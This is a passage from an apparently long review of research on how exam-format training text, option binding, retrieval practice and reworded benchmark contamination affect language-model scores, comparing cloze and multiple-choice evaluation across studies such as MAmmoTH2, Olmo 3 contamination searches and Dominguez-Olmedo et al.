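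Option binding depends somewhat on the usual letters. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first favoured A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. Chinchilla's correct letter heads relied partly on an option's position in the list, but they worked less well with random letters than with A to D. We would expect both results if the models had learned option binding from ordinary exams.

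The sequence is a composite, since nobody has traced every step in a single model. The evidence is also weaker for the early choice than for the late one. When Wong and colleagues patched the signal their probe had found at the end of the list, the answer hardly changed. Patching had a strong effect only at the last token before the letter. The early signal may therefore be a by-product of the choice rather than its cause.

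If the sequence is broadly right, a model can select the correct option and still fail to produce its letter. Training that supplies the missing steps then raises the score without improving the choice, which must be possible for the hidden-knowledge argument to hold. But these studies don't explain why a model selects an option, and it needs the same steps to turn its choice into a letter whether that choice is based on cues or knowledge.

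### Questions that make stored facts retrievable

Exam pages can also increase the number of questions a model can answer, partly because they contain facts about the subject. A chemistry quiz with an answer key, for example, contains facts about chemistry. Practice with questions may also help a model retrieve facts it has read elsewhere in ordinary prose.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this with 100,000 invented people, so no model could have been trained on the facts before. Each person had a six-sentence biography giving their birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Each fact had one question, and the model had to write out the exact answer, without any options to choose from.

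In one experiment, a small model was trained from scratch on biographies of a group of people, together with questions and answers about half of them. It was then tested on questions about the other half, for whom the training data had included biographies but no questions. It answered 86.6% correctly, or 77.7% when the biographies were more natural ones written by a language model.

In another, the model trained on the biographies first and saw the questions only in fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training on more specific data. It learned the answers for the practised half almost perfectly, but got only 9.7% right for the other half. It knew about a third of the birth dates, which always came right after the name, and little else. Varying the biographies improved this greatly:

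| When the model saw questions | Biographies | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| During pretraining | One per person | 86.6% |
| Only in fine-tuning | One per person | 9.7% |
| Only in fine-tuning | Five per person, in different words | 41% |
| Only in fine-tuning | One per person, in five sentence orders | 70% |
| Only in fine-tuning | Five per person, in different words and orders | 96.6% |

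Probes showed why. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe at the person's name could identify the employer only 2% of the time, and probes succeeded only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had learned the employer as the continuation of the preceding sentences, which doesn't help with a question that gives only a name. When it had trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could identify all six facts almost perfectly soon after the name.

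This is strong evidence that question-and-answer text can raise scores legitimately. The test questions were not in the training data, so contamination can't explain the result, and there were no distractors for a test-wise model to exploit. Because there were no distractors, the experiment also did not measure what listed options add.

The amount of practice was also extreme, with question-and-answer pairs making up four out of five training entries. Accuracy was lower when their share was smaller. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this with Meta's Llama, which got about 2% of its training tokens from a question-and-answer site. The table also shows that varied prose can have the same effect if some questions follow later in training. The web repeats well-known facts in many wordings, so practice with questions probably matters most for facts that appear rarely.

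The model learned to answer questions about people it had never practised on, but Allen-Zhu and Li have reservations about how it learned. It first picked up facts from the questions and only later linked them to the biographies, an unnatural-looking process that they compare to a student studying to pass the test.

### Practice with wrong answers

In Allen-Zhu and Li's first experiment, the model learned the facts and the questions at the same time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two. They trained two copies of a small model on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other also saw each fact as a question, a dialogue, an instruction and a short entry of the form "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new countries, using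 only statements.

Both copies could complete the statements about the new countries more than 99% of the time. The researchers then asked for the capitals as a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen. The copy trained only on statements scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts.

In a further experiment, the practice text gave every country the capital of a different country. A model that had practised on these false answers retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals in the list form. A model that had practised on currencies instead of capitals retrieved 90.0%. So even practising on false answers can help a model retrieve facts it learned from other sources.

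In this experiment, the model had learned the new capitals, and the earlier practice only enabled it to give them when asked. Exam-format text with useless content can therefore raise a score without the gain being fake. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for its own results, that synthetic questions and answers may teach models how to use knowledge as well as store it.

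### Question pages from the web

These experiments used invented facts and tidy text, but Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used real web pages in *MAmmoTH2*. They collected 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and trained a classifier to find similar pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, eventually gathering 18 million documents. Language models extracted about 5 million question-and-answer pairs from these and rewrote them, adding the reasoning where a page gave only the answer. The final dataset had 10 million pairs.

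Yue and colleagues then fine-tuned several base models on the pairs. They tested Mistral-7B on mathematics problems (MATH and GSM8K), problems that require applying theorems (TheoremQA), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), with the following results in percent correct.

| Test | Lists options | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No | 36.2 | 68.4 | 32.2 |
| MATH | No | 11.2 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
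| TheoremQA | Mostly no | 19.2 | 29.0 | 9.8 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | Yes | 50.1 | 62.4 | 12.3 |
| GPQA | Yes | 24.7 | 32.4 | 7.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | Yes | 74.2 | 81.7 | 7.5 |

The gains extended to tests without answer options, where they averaged 22.5 points, compared with 9.2 on the multiple-choice tests. The much larger Yi-34B showed the same pattern, gaining 19.1 points on MATH and only 0.5 on ARC-Challenge. Both models had more room to improve on MATH, so the gap between the gains may not mean much. But test-wiseness can't explain a gain of 25 points on problems without answer options.

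The subject of the questions mattered too. When Yue and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the science pairs alone, its ARC-Challenge score rose from 77.6 to 83.6 and its MMLU score from 51.4 to 58.9. (The starting scores differ from those in the table.) Fine-tuning on the mathematics pairs alone left MMLU almost unchanged, at 51.6, and lowered ARC-Challenge to 74.1. If practice in answering questions were enough, the mathematics pairs should have helped as well. Science pages may list options more often than mathematics pages do, in which case the two sets also differed in format exposure.

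The results are weaker evidence about exam pages as they appear on the web. In a preliminary experiment, Yue and colleagues trained on the raw documents and saw only limited gains. Advertisements and other clutter may partly explain this, but the raw pages also lacked much of the reasoning that language models later added. On all of these tests, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so practice with worked solutions would have helped directly. Some of the gain probably came from the larger models that wrote those solutions. Yue and colleagues also checked for contamination only by removing pages that shared ten consecutive words with a test, which would miss reworded questions.

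A large gain from question-based training can also raise doubts about the benchmarks. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) note that a medical model trained on multiple-choice questions improved by 18.6% on medical benchmarks, while one trained on a much larger clinical corpus improved by only 4%. They doubt that the benchmarks measure understanding. Given the experiments on retrieval, the questions may instead have taught the model to use medical knowledge it already had. The two gains alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

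### Option binding can be learned only once

Even if option binding explains an early jump in scores, it can't explain gains indefinitely. By the accuracy formula in the first section, making binding perfect while everything else stays the same adds

gain = K·(1 − b)·(1 − g)

where K is again the share of known answers, b the reliability of binding and g the hit rate on the rest. The model in the first section's example, which knew 40% of the answers and otherwise guessed blindly, gained 30 points in this way. It would have gained only 3 if binding had already worked 90% of the time. A model that knows 90% of the answers could still gain nearly 7 points from the same improvement, because it has more knowledge to lose through faulty binding. Once b reaches 1 the gain is zero, and a further rise has to come from better knowledge or retrieval, from contamination or from test-wiseness.

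Evaluators can check how much a model could still gain from learning the exam format. Wiegreffe and colleagues built a task of questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four lettered colours. Every model they tested could name the colour when there were no options, so a wrong letter meant the model had failed to match the answer to its letter. Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on this task but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag, so trouble with letters can't be what holds down their scores on those benchmarks. Olmo 7B learned to match answers to letters early in pretraining, between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

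A model that scores perfectly on the colour task may still make binding errors on other tasks. Colours are single words, and matching a letter to one of ten long options may be harder. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the gap between the scores for the right letter and the other letters kept growing long after the model had mastered the task. A wider gap wouldn't change the model's accuracy when an evaluator compares only the four letters, but it could help when the model has to write the answer itself, by making it less likely to write something else.

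### Whether retrieval carries over to other formats

The retrieval argument has a limit, because practice may help only with requests that resemble it. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, two of the test wordings shared no pair of consecutive tokens with the practice wordings. Practice raised accuracy on these only from 3.9% to 16.5% and from 0.0% to 22.7%. Accuracy on another wording fell from 89.5% to 80.1%. The last few words before the answer mattered most.

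Most exam-format text has "Answer:" or something similar in that position. If larger models behave the same way, training on many exams would help them most with prompts that end like an exam question and less with questions phrased the way people normally ask them. Cloze prompts often end with "Answer:" too, so format exposure could also raise cloze scores.

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied carry-over with real benchmark questions. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, and measured the share a model could solve in all four formats. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions alone mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy and left this share largely unchanged. Fine-tuning on all four formats raised it from 12.08% to 19.61% for GLM4-9B,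 an open Chinese model.

The inflation view predicts a gain confined to multiple-choice questions. But the same pattern would appear if the model had learned to retrieve real knowledge only in that format, and multiple-choice scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference may matter little to users, who, as Liu and colleagues point out, rarely ask questions in multiple-choice form.

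Some of what models learn from multiple-choice training carries over to questions without options. In *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), models trained on correct solutions to rewritten versions of hard problems and then attempted the originals, which had no options. A model trained on four-option versions solved 11.1% of the originals, compared with 15.5% after training on ten-option versions and 18.9% after fill-in-the-blank versions. The four-option format, the most common in benchmarks, transferred least. Because the models were trained and tested on the same underlying problems, some of their success may reflect remembered answers.

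## The view that the gain is contamination that filters miss

On a third view, exam-format text often contains the test's own questions in different words, so the apparent effect of the format is ordinary leakage. The inflation view and the view that the gain is real both assume that the text doesn't contain those questions.

Exam benchmarks and quiz pages draw on the same questions. Teachers adapt each other's questions, and a school syllabus covers a limited number of standard facts. A large collection of chemistry quizzes will therefore probably include versions of many of MMLU's chemistry questions, and text matching finds only those that keep the original wording. If so, a developer who adds filtered exam-format text also adds reworded test questions, and an experiment that varies the amount of exam-format text also varies the amount of contamination.

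### How a reworded question gets past a filter

Most filters look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. To filter with 13-grams, a developer lists every 13-word run in the test and removes any training document that contains one. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reviews the procedures that developers disclosed for nine model releases. Every method the developers named works by matching text. The n-grams ranged in length from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions filtering by meaning, and it doesn't describe the method.

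A paraphrase easily passes such a filter. "Which material makes up most of Earth's core?" and "The core of the Earth consists mainly of which substance?" mean the same thing but share no two consecutive words. Short questions can pass even without rewording. The first question above has only eight words, so a 13-word match would have to include words from the options, and a page that lists the options in a different order would usually break the match.

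Matching on shorter n-grams would catch more duplicates, but it would also remove a lot of uncontaminated text. "Which of the following is an example of" is eight words long and could begin a question on any subject. This problem is worse for exam-format text than for most other kinds, because question writers rely on stock phrases.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

To find out how many duplicates get through, Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes that data. They covered all of the data used after pretraining and a random 1% of the pretraining data, and looked for matches to four tests:

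- MBPP sets short programming tasks in Python.
- CodeForces sets problems from programming competitions.
- MuSR, in the part they used, gives a long story and asks which of two suspects committed the murder.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles.

The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and used the embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test item. For the two programming tests, a language model then judged whether these examples were duplicates, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it flagged. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the first model wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicates. The true numbers are therefore probably higher than reported.

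Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, and so did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The search found few reworded versions of the ZebraLogic puzzles, but it found verbatim copies of about half the test. The Olmo team has since fixed this mistake. The search found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries.

The high figures for programming depend on a broad definition of "duplicate." Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its "duplicate" is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. A programmer who can solve the second problem can solve the first, but most teachers would call this learning a technique. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs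 and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm. Paraphrases in the same language made up 10% and 19% of the pairs, respectively.

The definition also makes the filters look less effective, since text matching can't connect two problems that share only an algorithm. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. But paraphrases alone made up a larger share of the MBPP pairs than all the filters together removed, so the filters also missed most of the plain rewordings.

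### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how such duplicates affect scores. They split three of the benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of the questions in one half, and tested it on the original questions in both halves. The reworded versions were new stories built on the same facts for MuSR, paraphrases for ZebraLogic, and paraphrased tasks with new solutions for MBPP. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked reasoning for the training examples. The table gives the percentage correct.

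| Test | Before | Exact copies, trained half | Exact copies, other half | Reworded, trained half | Reworded, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, and reworded mysteries helped as much as exact copies. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied tasks, while reworded ones helped with both halves. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases had almost no effect on accuracy, and a heavier rewording lowered it by nearly 9 points.

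The researchers call a gain shallow if it reaches the rest of the benchmark but not related tests. After training on MuSR, Olmo 3 did no better on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, and after training on ZebraLogic it did no better on ARC-Challenge. Neither comparison is strong, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge covers science rather than logic. The gain did transfer in the best-matched comparison, from MBPP to HumanEval, both sets of Python tasks. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger rise than on MBPP itself.

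These experiments used nothing but duplicates as training data. A further experiment used a more realistic dose. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and then trained fresh copies of the models on the same set with 500 examples replaced by duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, the duplicates had raised accuracy by the following number of points:

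| Model | Reworded, duplicated half | Reworded, other half | Exact copies, duplicated half | Exact copies, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 23.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 38.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 37.7 | 11.7 |

The gain on the other half can't come from leaked answers, because the added examples included no version of those mysteries. Subtracting it from the gain on the duplicated half gives a rough estimate of how much a model gains from having seen a particular question. The estimate is 23 to 32 points for exact copies and 3 to 6 points for reworded ones. Most of what the models learned from the reworded mysteries therefore helped with any MuSR mystery. The Olmo figures need some caution, because part of the 11.4-point gain on the other half came from a late fall in the score of the model trained without duplicates.

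### From puzzles to knowledge exams

All four tests measure coding or reasoning, while exams like MMLU mostly measure factual knowledge. The filters have the same weakness on these exams, because paraphrased biology questions escape text matching as easily as paraphrased programming tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues cite an earlier study that did include MMLU, in which Shuo Yang and others (2023) found that training on reworded test questions raises scores on the original questions.

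The broad definition of a semantic duplicate, which counts any text sufficient to answer a question, does not suit knowledge exams. Under that definition, a textbook sentence stating that Earth's core is mostly iron would be a duplicate of the question about the core, and learning the subject would be contamination. For a knowledge exam, a semantic duplicate has to be a version of the question itself.

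The spread to unseen questions probably carries over only in part from MuSR to knowledge exams. Practice with one murder mystery teaches a method for solving others, but a leaked answer about Earth's core doesn't help with a question about cell division. On a knowledge exam, leakage should mainly raise scores on the leaked questions. A gain that also appeared on unrelated questions would suggest format exposure, through option binding, test-wiseness or better retrieval. Repeating the half-benchmark experiment on MMLU would separate leakage from format exposure better than running it on MuSR does.

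### Exam questions on the open web

*BenchMarker* gives the best evidence of how many exam questions circulate online. It searched Google for up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, entering each question together with its right answer, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the results contained the same item. A page that only stated the relevant fact did not count. The search found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions, 45% of MMLU and 39% of ARC, but almost none of HellaSwag. Many of the exam questions were on flashcard and tutoring sites, where a developer collecting exam-format text would look.

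Ten commercial models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that were online and 75% on the rest. If leakage caused the entire difference, it would add 4.5 points to the average MMLU score, since 45% of the questions were online. But the other benchmarks give little support to this explanation. The models scored 3 points higher on the online questions in ARC, but slightly lower on the online questions in eight of the 12 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which had the largest share online. Part of the MMLU gap may therefore exist because the online questions were easier.

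The gap could understate the effect of leakage because the search often missed copies that people could find by hand and counted only exact or nearly exact ones. A question that circulates only in reworded form is therefore counted in the "clean" group and raises its accuracy. On the other hand, a copy on the web isn't necessarily in the training data, and exact copies are the ones that filters catch best. Removing the online questions left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, so leakage of this kind doesn't seem to favour one major developer over another.

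### How much leakage a gap would require

Some arithmetic shows how much leakage it would take to explain a given gap. Suppose a share *f* of the questions has leaked, and a model answers 95% of those correctly and 55% of the rest. Then

score = 0.95f + 0.55(1 − f) = 0.55 + 0.40f

If 10% of the questions have leaked, the score rises by 4 points. At that rate, a 7-point gap requires 17.5% of the questions to have leaked (0.07/0.40), which on MMLU is about 2,500 of 14,000. Enough of MMLU is online for this to be possible. If the gap is between two models, one would have to have memorised an additional 17.5% of the test compared with the other.

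The gain depends heavily on how much each leaked question helps. If a model answers leaked questions correctly with probability *m*, and would have answered a share *s* of them correctly without the leak, its score rises by *f*(*m* − *s*), where *f* is the share of test questions that leaked.

| Accuracy on leaked questions (m) | Accuracy without the leak (s) | Gain if 10% leaked | Leaked share needed for 7 points |
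|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 4 points | 17.5% |
| 95% | 75% | 2 points | 35% |
| 75% | 55% | 2 points | 35% |
| 60% | 55% | 0.5 points | Impossible |

In the second row, the leaked questions are easier than average, as they would be if they covered well-known facts. In the third, the model recalls only some of the leaked answers. The last row assumes that leakage raises the chance of answering a question correctly by 5 percentage points, about the effect of the reworded MuSR mysteries, so the score would rise by only 5 points even if every question had leaked. Reworded exam questions may well help more than reworded mysteries, because they are short and one remembered fact can be enough to answer them. But leakage can explain a large gap only if reworded questions help nearly as much as exact copies, and the MuSR results don't support that. Strong models also have less to gain. A model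 that would score 90% without leakage gains less than 1 point if 17.5% of the questions leak.

*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that 95% is a realistic figure for leaked questions. The researchers trained four models on 300 benchmark questions each and compared ways of detecting which questions the models had seen. Their preferred method has a model write out a question's options and flags the question if the result is close enough to the original. When they applied it to MMLU with several widely used models, accuracy on the flagged questions ranged from 39% for DeepSeek-7B to 96% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a model can apparently remember a question's text without knowing the answer. But false alarms also lower these percentages, and a strong model would do well on the flagged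 questions anyway.

The method flagged more questions in MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject than in any other. All the questions there use the same few options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong", so a model can reproduce them without having seen the particular question. Familiarity with the format can therefore trigger false alarms in a contamination detector.

Hidayat and colleagues also report that accuracy fell after they removed the leaked questions, 47% of MMLU. This drop is weak evidence of inflation, because they removed a question only if the method flagged it for at least one model that also answered it correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and a useless detector flags 30 at random. The model got about 18 of those 30 right, and removing just those 18 leaves 42 right out of 82, or 51%. When the researchers removed all flagged questions, right or wrong, some models' scores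 rose.

### Where contamination ends and practice begins

The hardest results to classify are gains on test questions that have no duplicate in the training data. For example, training on reworded mysteries from one half of MuSR raised scores on the other half by 10 to 11 points. This gain can be read as contamination, because the model trained on versions of the test's own questions, or as an effect of format, because it had never seen any version of the questions on which it improved.

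*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as information in the training data that gives "a signal for the correct label" of at least one test item. This includes paraphrased or reformatted test questions. The definition excludes prior task understanding, the paper's term for skill at a kind of task that a model has learned from other examples. By this definition, the duplicated half of MuSR was contaminated. The gain on the other half came from training on the test task, which means training on data that resembles the test's tasks but doesn't include its questions.

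Palavalli and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of leaked test items separately from the effect of practice on similar items. They gave GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, extra pretraining on either test items or other items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned it on a third set. In summarising articles and conversations, the other items usually helped about as much as the test items. In reading comprehension, the test items tended to help more, even when GPT-3.5 had rewritten the answers. Practice and leakage can thus both raise a score, in proportions that vary with the task. When they converted the leaked questions to multiple choice, the leak still helped on the open-ended test, but less than in the original format.

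The MuSR experiment didn't include a model trained on new mysteries with the same style and kind of worked reasoning but no duplicates of the test. If such a model gained as much on the other half, the duplicates would have worked simply as practice. The researchers trained a model on the existing texts closest to MuSR, which barely changed its score, but those texts weren't mysteries of this kind. For MBPP, the closest texts were much better matched. Training on those that weren't duplicates added only 2.4 points, compared with 7.2 on the other half after training on reworded tasks. That favours contamination, although the reworded tasks also had the advantage of solutions written by a much stronger model.

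For exams, researchers can also change how they ask the questions. Robinson and colleagues argued that memorised answers should raise cloze scores too, and some researchers have used rewritten versions of ARC and HellaSwag on that basis to argue against contamination. Others use prompts that a model could answer only if it had memorised the question.

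## Cloze scoring against multiple-choice scoring

If exposure to the exam format raises scores without adding knowledge, the gain should disappear under cloze scoring, where the model doesn't see the options. Added knowledge should raise both cloze and multiple-choice scores. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options can't affect a cloze score. A preference for certain answer letters or a habit of picking the odd one out can't affect it either.

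A few cues remain under cloze scoring. A model may assign a low probability to a distractor containing "always" even when the option is scored on its own, and the corrections for answer length are imperfect. But most of what a model could gain from the exam format depends on having the options together in the prompt.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and cover the period in which developers began to add exam-like data to pretraining.

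Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models at November 2023 because technical reports began in late 2023 to mention practices that bring training closer to the tests. Some developers, including those of Qwen and Olmo 1.7, put instruction data into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote part of the data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did best on benchmarks. The researchers call these practices "training on the test task" and regard them as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

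A newer model may also score higher simply because its developer spent more compute on it, meaning more arithmetic operations in pretraining. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this estimate Llama 2 70B, which read 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, which read 15 trillion, took 7.2 × 10²³. To compare models at equal compute, the researchers fitted this equation:

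A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing (0.25 on MMLU), and ε is noise. Compute has no effect until log C reaches the threshold cₑ, after which accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute. Treating this lead as the same at every scale is a simplification, since many of the small older models scored at chance.

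On MMLU in its usual multiple-choice form, θ was 7.3 points. The researchers also scored MMLU by cloze. In that comparison, the newer models led by 6.8 points when scored on answer letters, but the two groups' cloze scores differed by 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag allowed the reverse test, from cloze to multiple choice. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard scored both by cloze, and the newer models had no significant lead on those scores. Rewriting the same questions with lettered options produced large gaps. The table gives the absolute gap between the two groups of models in percentage points. The last column shows the gap that remained after every model was trained on the same set of multiple-choice questions.

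| Benchmark | Cloze | Letters | Letters, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. Each row compares the same models on the same questions, so the newer models' lead depends on including the answer options in the prompt.

This is also evidence against contamination as the main cause, since memorised answers should raise cloze scores too. The exception is a model that memorised only the answer letters, which wouldn't help it on cloze. The newer models could have learned the letters for MMLU and ARC from quiz pages. That is much less likely for HellaSwag, which hardly appears online and has no standard answer letters because evaluators usually score it by cloze.

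### Giving every model the same practice

The last column of the table comes from the adjustment that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose. Nobody can remove the practice a model has already had, so they give every model more. They fine-tuned all 56 models for three passes over MMLU's auxiliary training set, which contains about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks.

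After the practice, the newer models lost their 7.3-point lead on MMLU, and the older models scored half a point higher, which isn't a significant difference. The older models gained far more from the practice, and some that had been at chance gained more than 10 points. The newer models' small gains are consistent with their having already had similar practice.

The fine-tuning settings may have suited the older models better, so the researchers searched for the best learning rate for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models then scored half a point higher than the older ones, but the difference was still not significant.

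They also tried to create the gap using only the older models. They fine-tuned one copy of each on the practice questions for a single pass and left another unchanged. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both sets were then fine-tuned on practice questions, the difference was 0.6 points. A simple classifier using compute and MMLU score distinguished older models from newer ones 65% of the time, but distinguished the fine-tuned older models from newer ones only 52% of the time, close to chance.

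The adjustment changes some rankings. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2, while the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on a curated collection with probably little exam-like text, all scored at chance. After it, the three families followed much the same trend of score against compute. The researchers also measured how much models released after November 2023 had raised the best MMLU score at each level of compute. The adjustment reduced that improvement to about a sixth of its apparent size.

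On the ten-option MMLU-Pro, the lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4 but remained significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the models learned little about answering with E or later letters from the practice questions, most of which had four options. When they randomly discarded wrong options from MMLU-Pro to leave four per question, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, it fell from 1.4 points to 0.2. These figures do not rule out a small real advantage on hard questions.

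The main MMLU result also leaves room for a small gain in knowledge. In a separate causal analysis, the researchers estimated the effect of a model being newer, apart from any extra practice, at −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9. This gives a 95% interval of about −2.2 to +1.4 points, which rules out better knowledge as the source of most of a 7-point lead, but not of a point or so.

### Option binding or test-wiseness

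A gain that disappears under cloze scoring isn't necessarily inflation, because removing the options removes the need for option binding as well as most opportunities for test-wiseness. The accuracy formula from the first section shows that either could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose two models each know 30% of the answers and guess blindly on the rest. If one binds perfectly and the other binds correctly on only 70% of the questions it knows, the first leads by 6.75 points (0.30 × 0.30 × 0.75). If both bind perfectly, but one has learned enough cues to get 35% of the unknown questions right, it leads by 7 points (0.70 × 0.10). In both cases, the two models' cloze scores could be identical.

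For the weakest older models, binding must be a large part of the explanation. The Pythia models scored at chance with letters, but Gu and colleagues report a cloze score of 37.7% on MMLU for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, so its letter score understated its knowledge. Without binding, it also couldn't have used most cues.

The HellaSwag results support the same conclusion. HellaSwag's machine-written endings are unlikely to share many cues with school exams, so if the newer models had mainly learned the habits of exam writers, their lead should have been smaller on HellaSwag than on MMLU. It was larger, and practice on MMLU's auxiliary questions still removed it. Binding would carry over between two such different tests much more easily than knowledge of the cues question writers leave.

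For older models that could already answer by letter, such as Llama 2 70B, the evidence doesn't settle how much of any remaining gap came from binding. A hybrid formulation described by Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* could help. The prompt lists the options without letters, and the evaluator scores the text of each one, so a model can compare the options without having to name a letter. If the newer models kept their lead in the hybrid, they would be better at comparing options, fairly or by means of cues, and if they lost it, the lead would have come from binding.

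### Practice and sudden jumps in ability

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do. MMLU was a standard example because scores stayed near 25% over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed. Forecasters can't use the flat scores of smaller models to predict when larger ones will improve.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of the jump depends on practice with the format. They fine-tuned the older models on the auxiliary questions, tested them at intervals, and each time estimated how much pretraining compute it takes for MMLU scores to rise above chance. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute.

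| Practice examples | Compute at which scores leave chance | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Without practice, a model needed roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B to beat chance. After practice on 64,000 examples, it needed only about a twentieth as much, the compute used to train Pythia 410M. The straight line also fit better at each stage, so small models' scores predicted large models' scores better.

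MMLU scores still jumped sharply when the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score, a smoother measure based on the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. This counts against an older explanation, that the jump appears because accuracy gives no credit for a rising probability on the right answer until that answer ranks first. Cloze scoring gave a smoother trend even with accuracy, and the researchers recommend it for predicting performance from small models.

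Gu and colleagues found the same change within a single model when they tracked the MMLU scores of OLMo-7B-0424, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI, during training. Its letter score stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, so that score alone would have missed the early progress visible in the cloze score. After that, the letter score rose above the cloze score, which levelled off.

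The number of training tokens a model needs before its letter score on MMLU beats chance varies a great deal. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites the report on SmolLM2, Hugging Face's family of small models, which found that its score began to beat chance only after 6 trillion tokens, fifteen times as many as OLMo-7B-0424 needed. SmolLM2 is smaller, which may explain part of the difference, and the two developers used different data. According to the same 2025 paper, the problem is negligible or absent in models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

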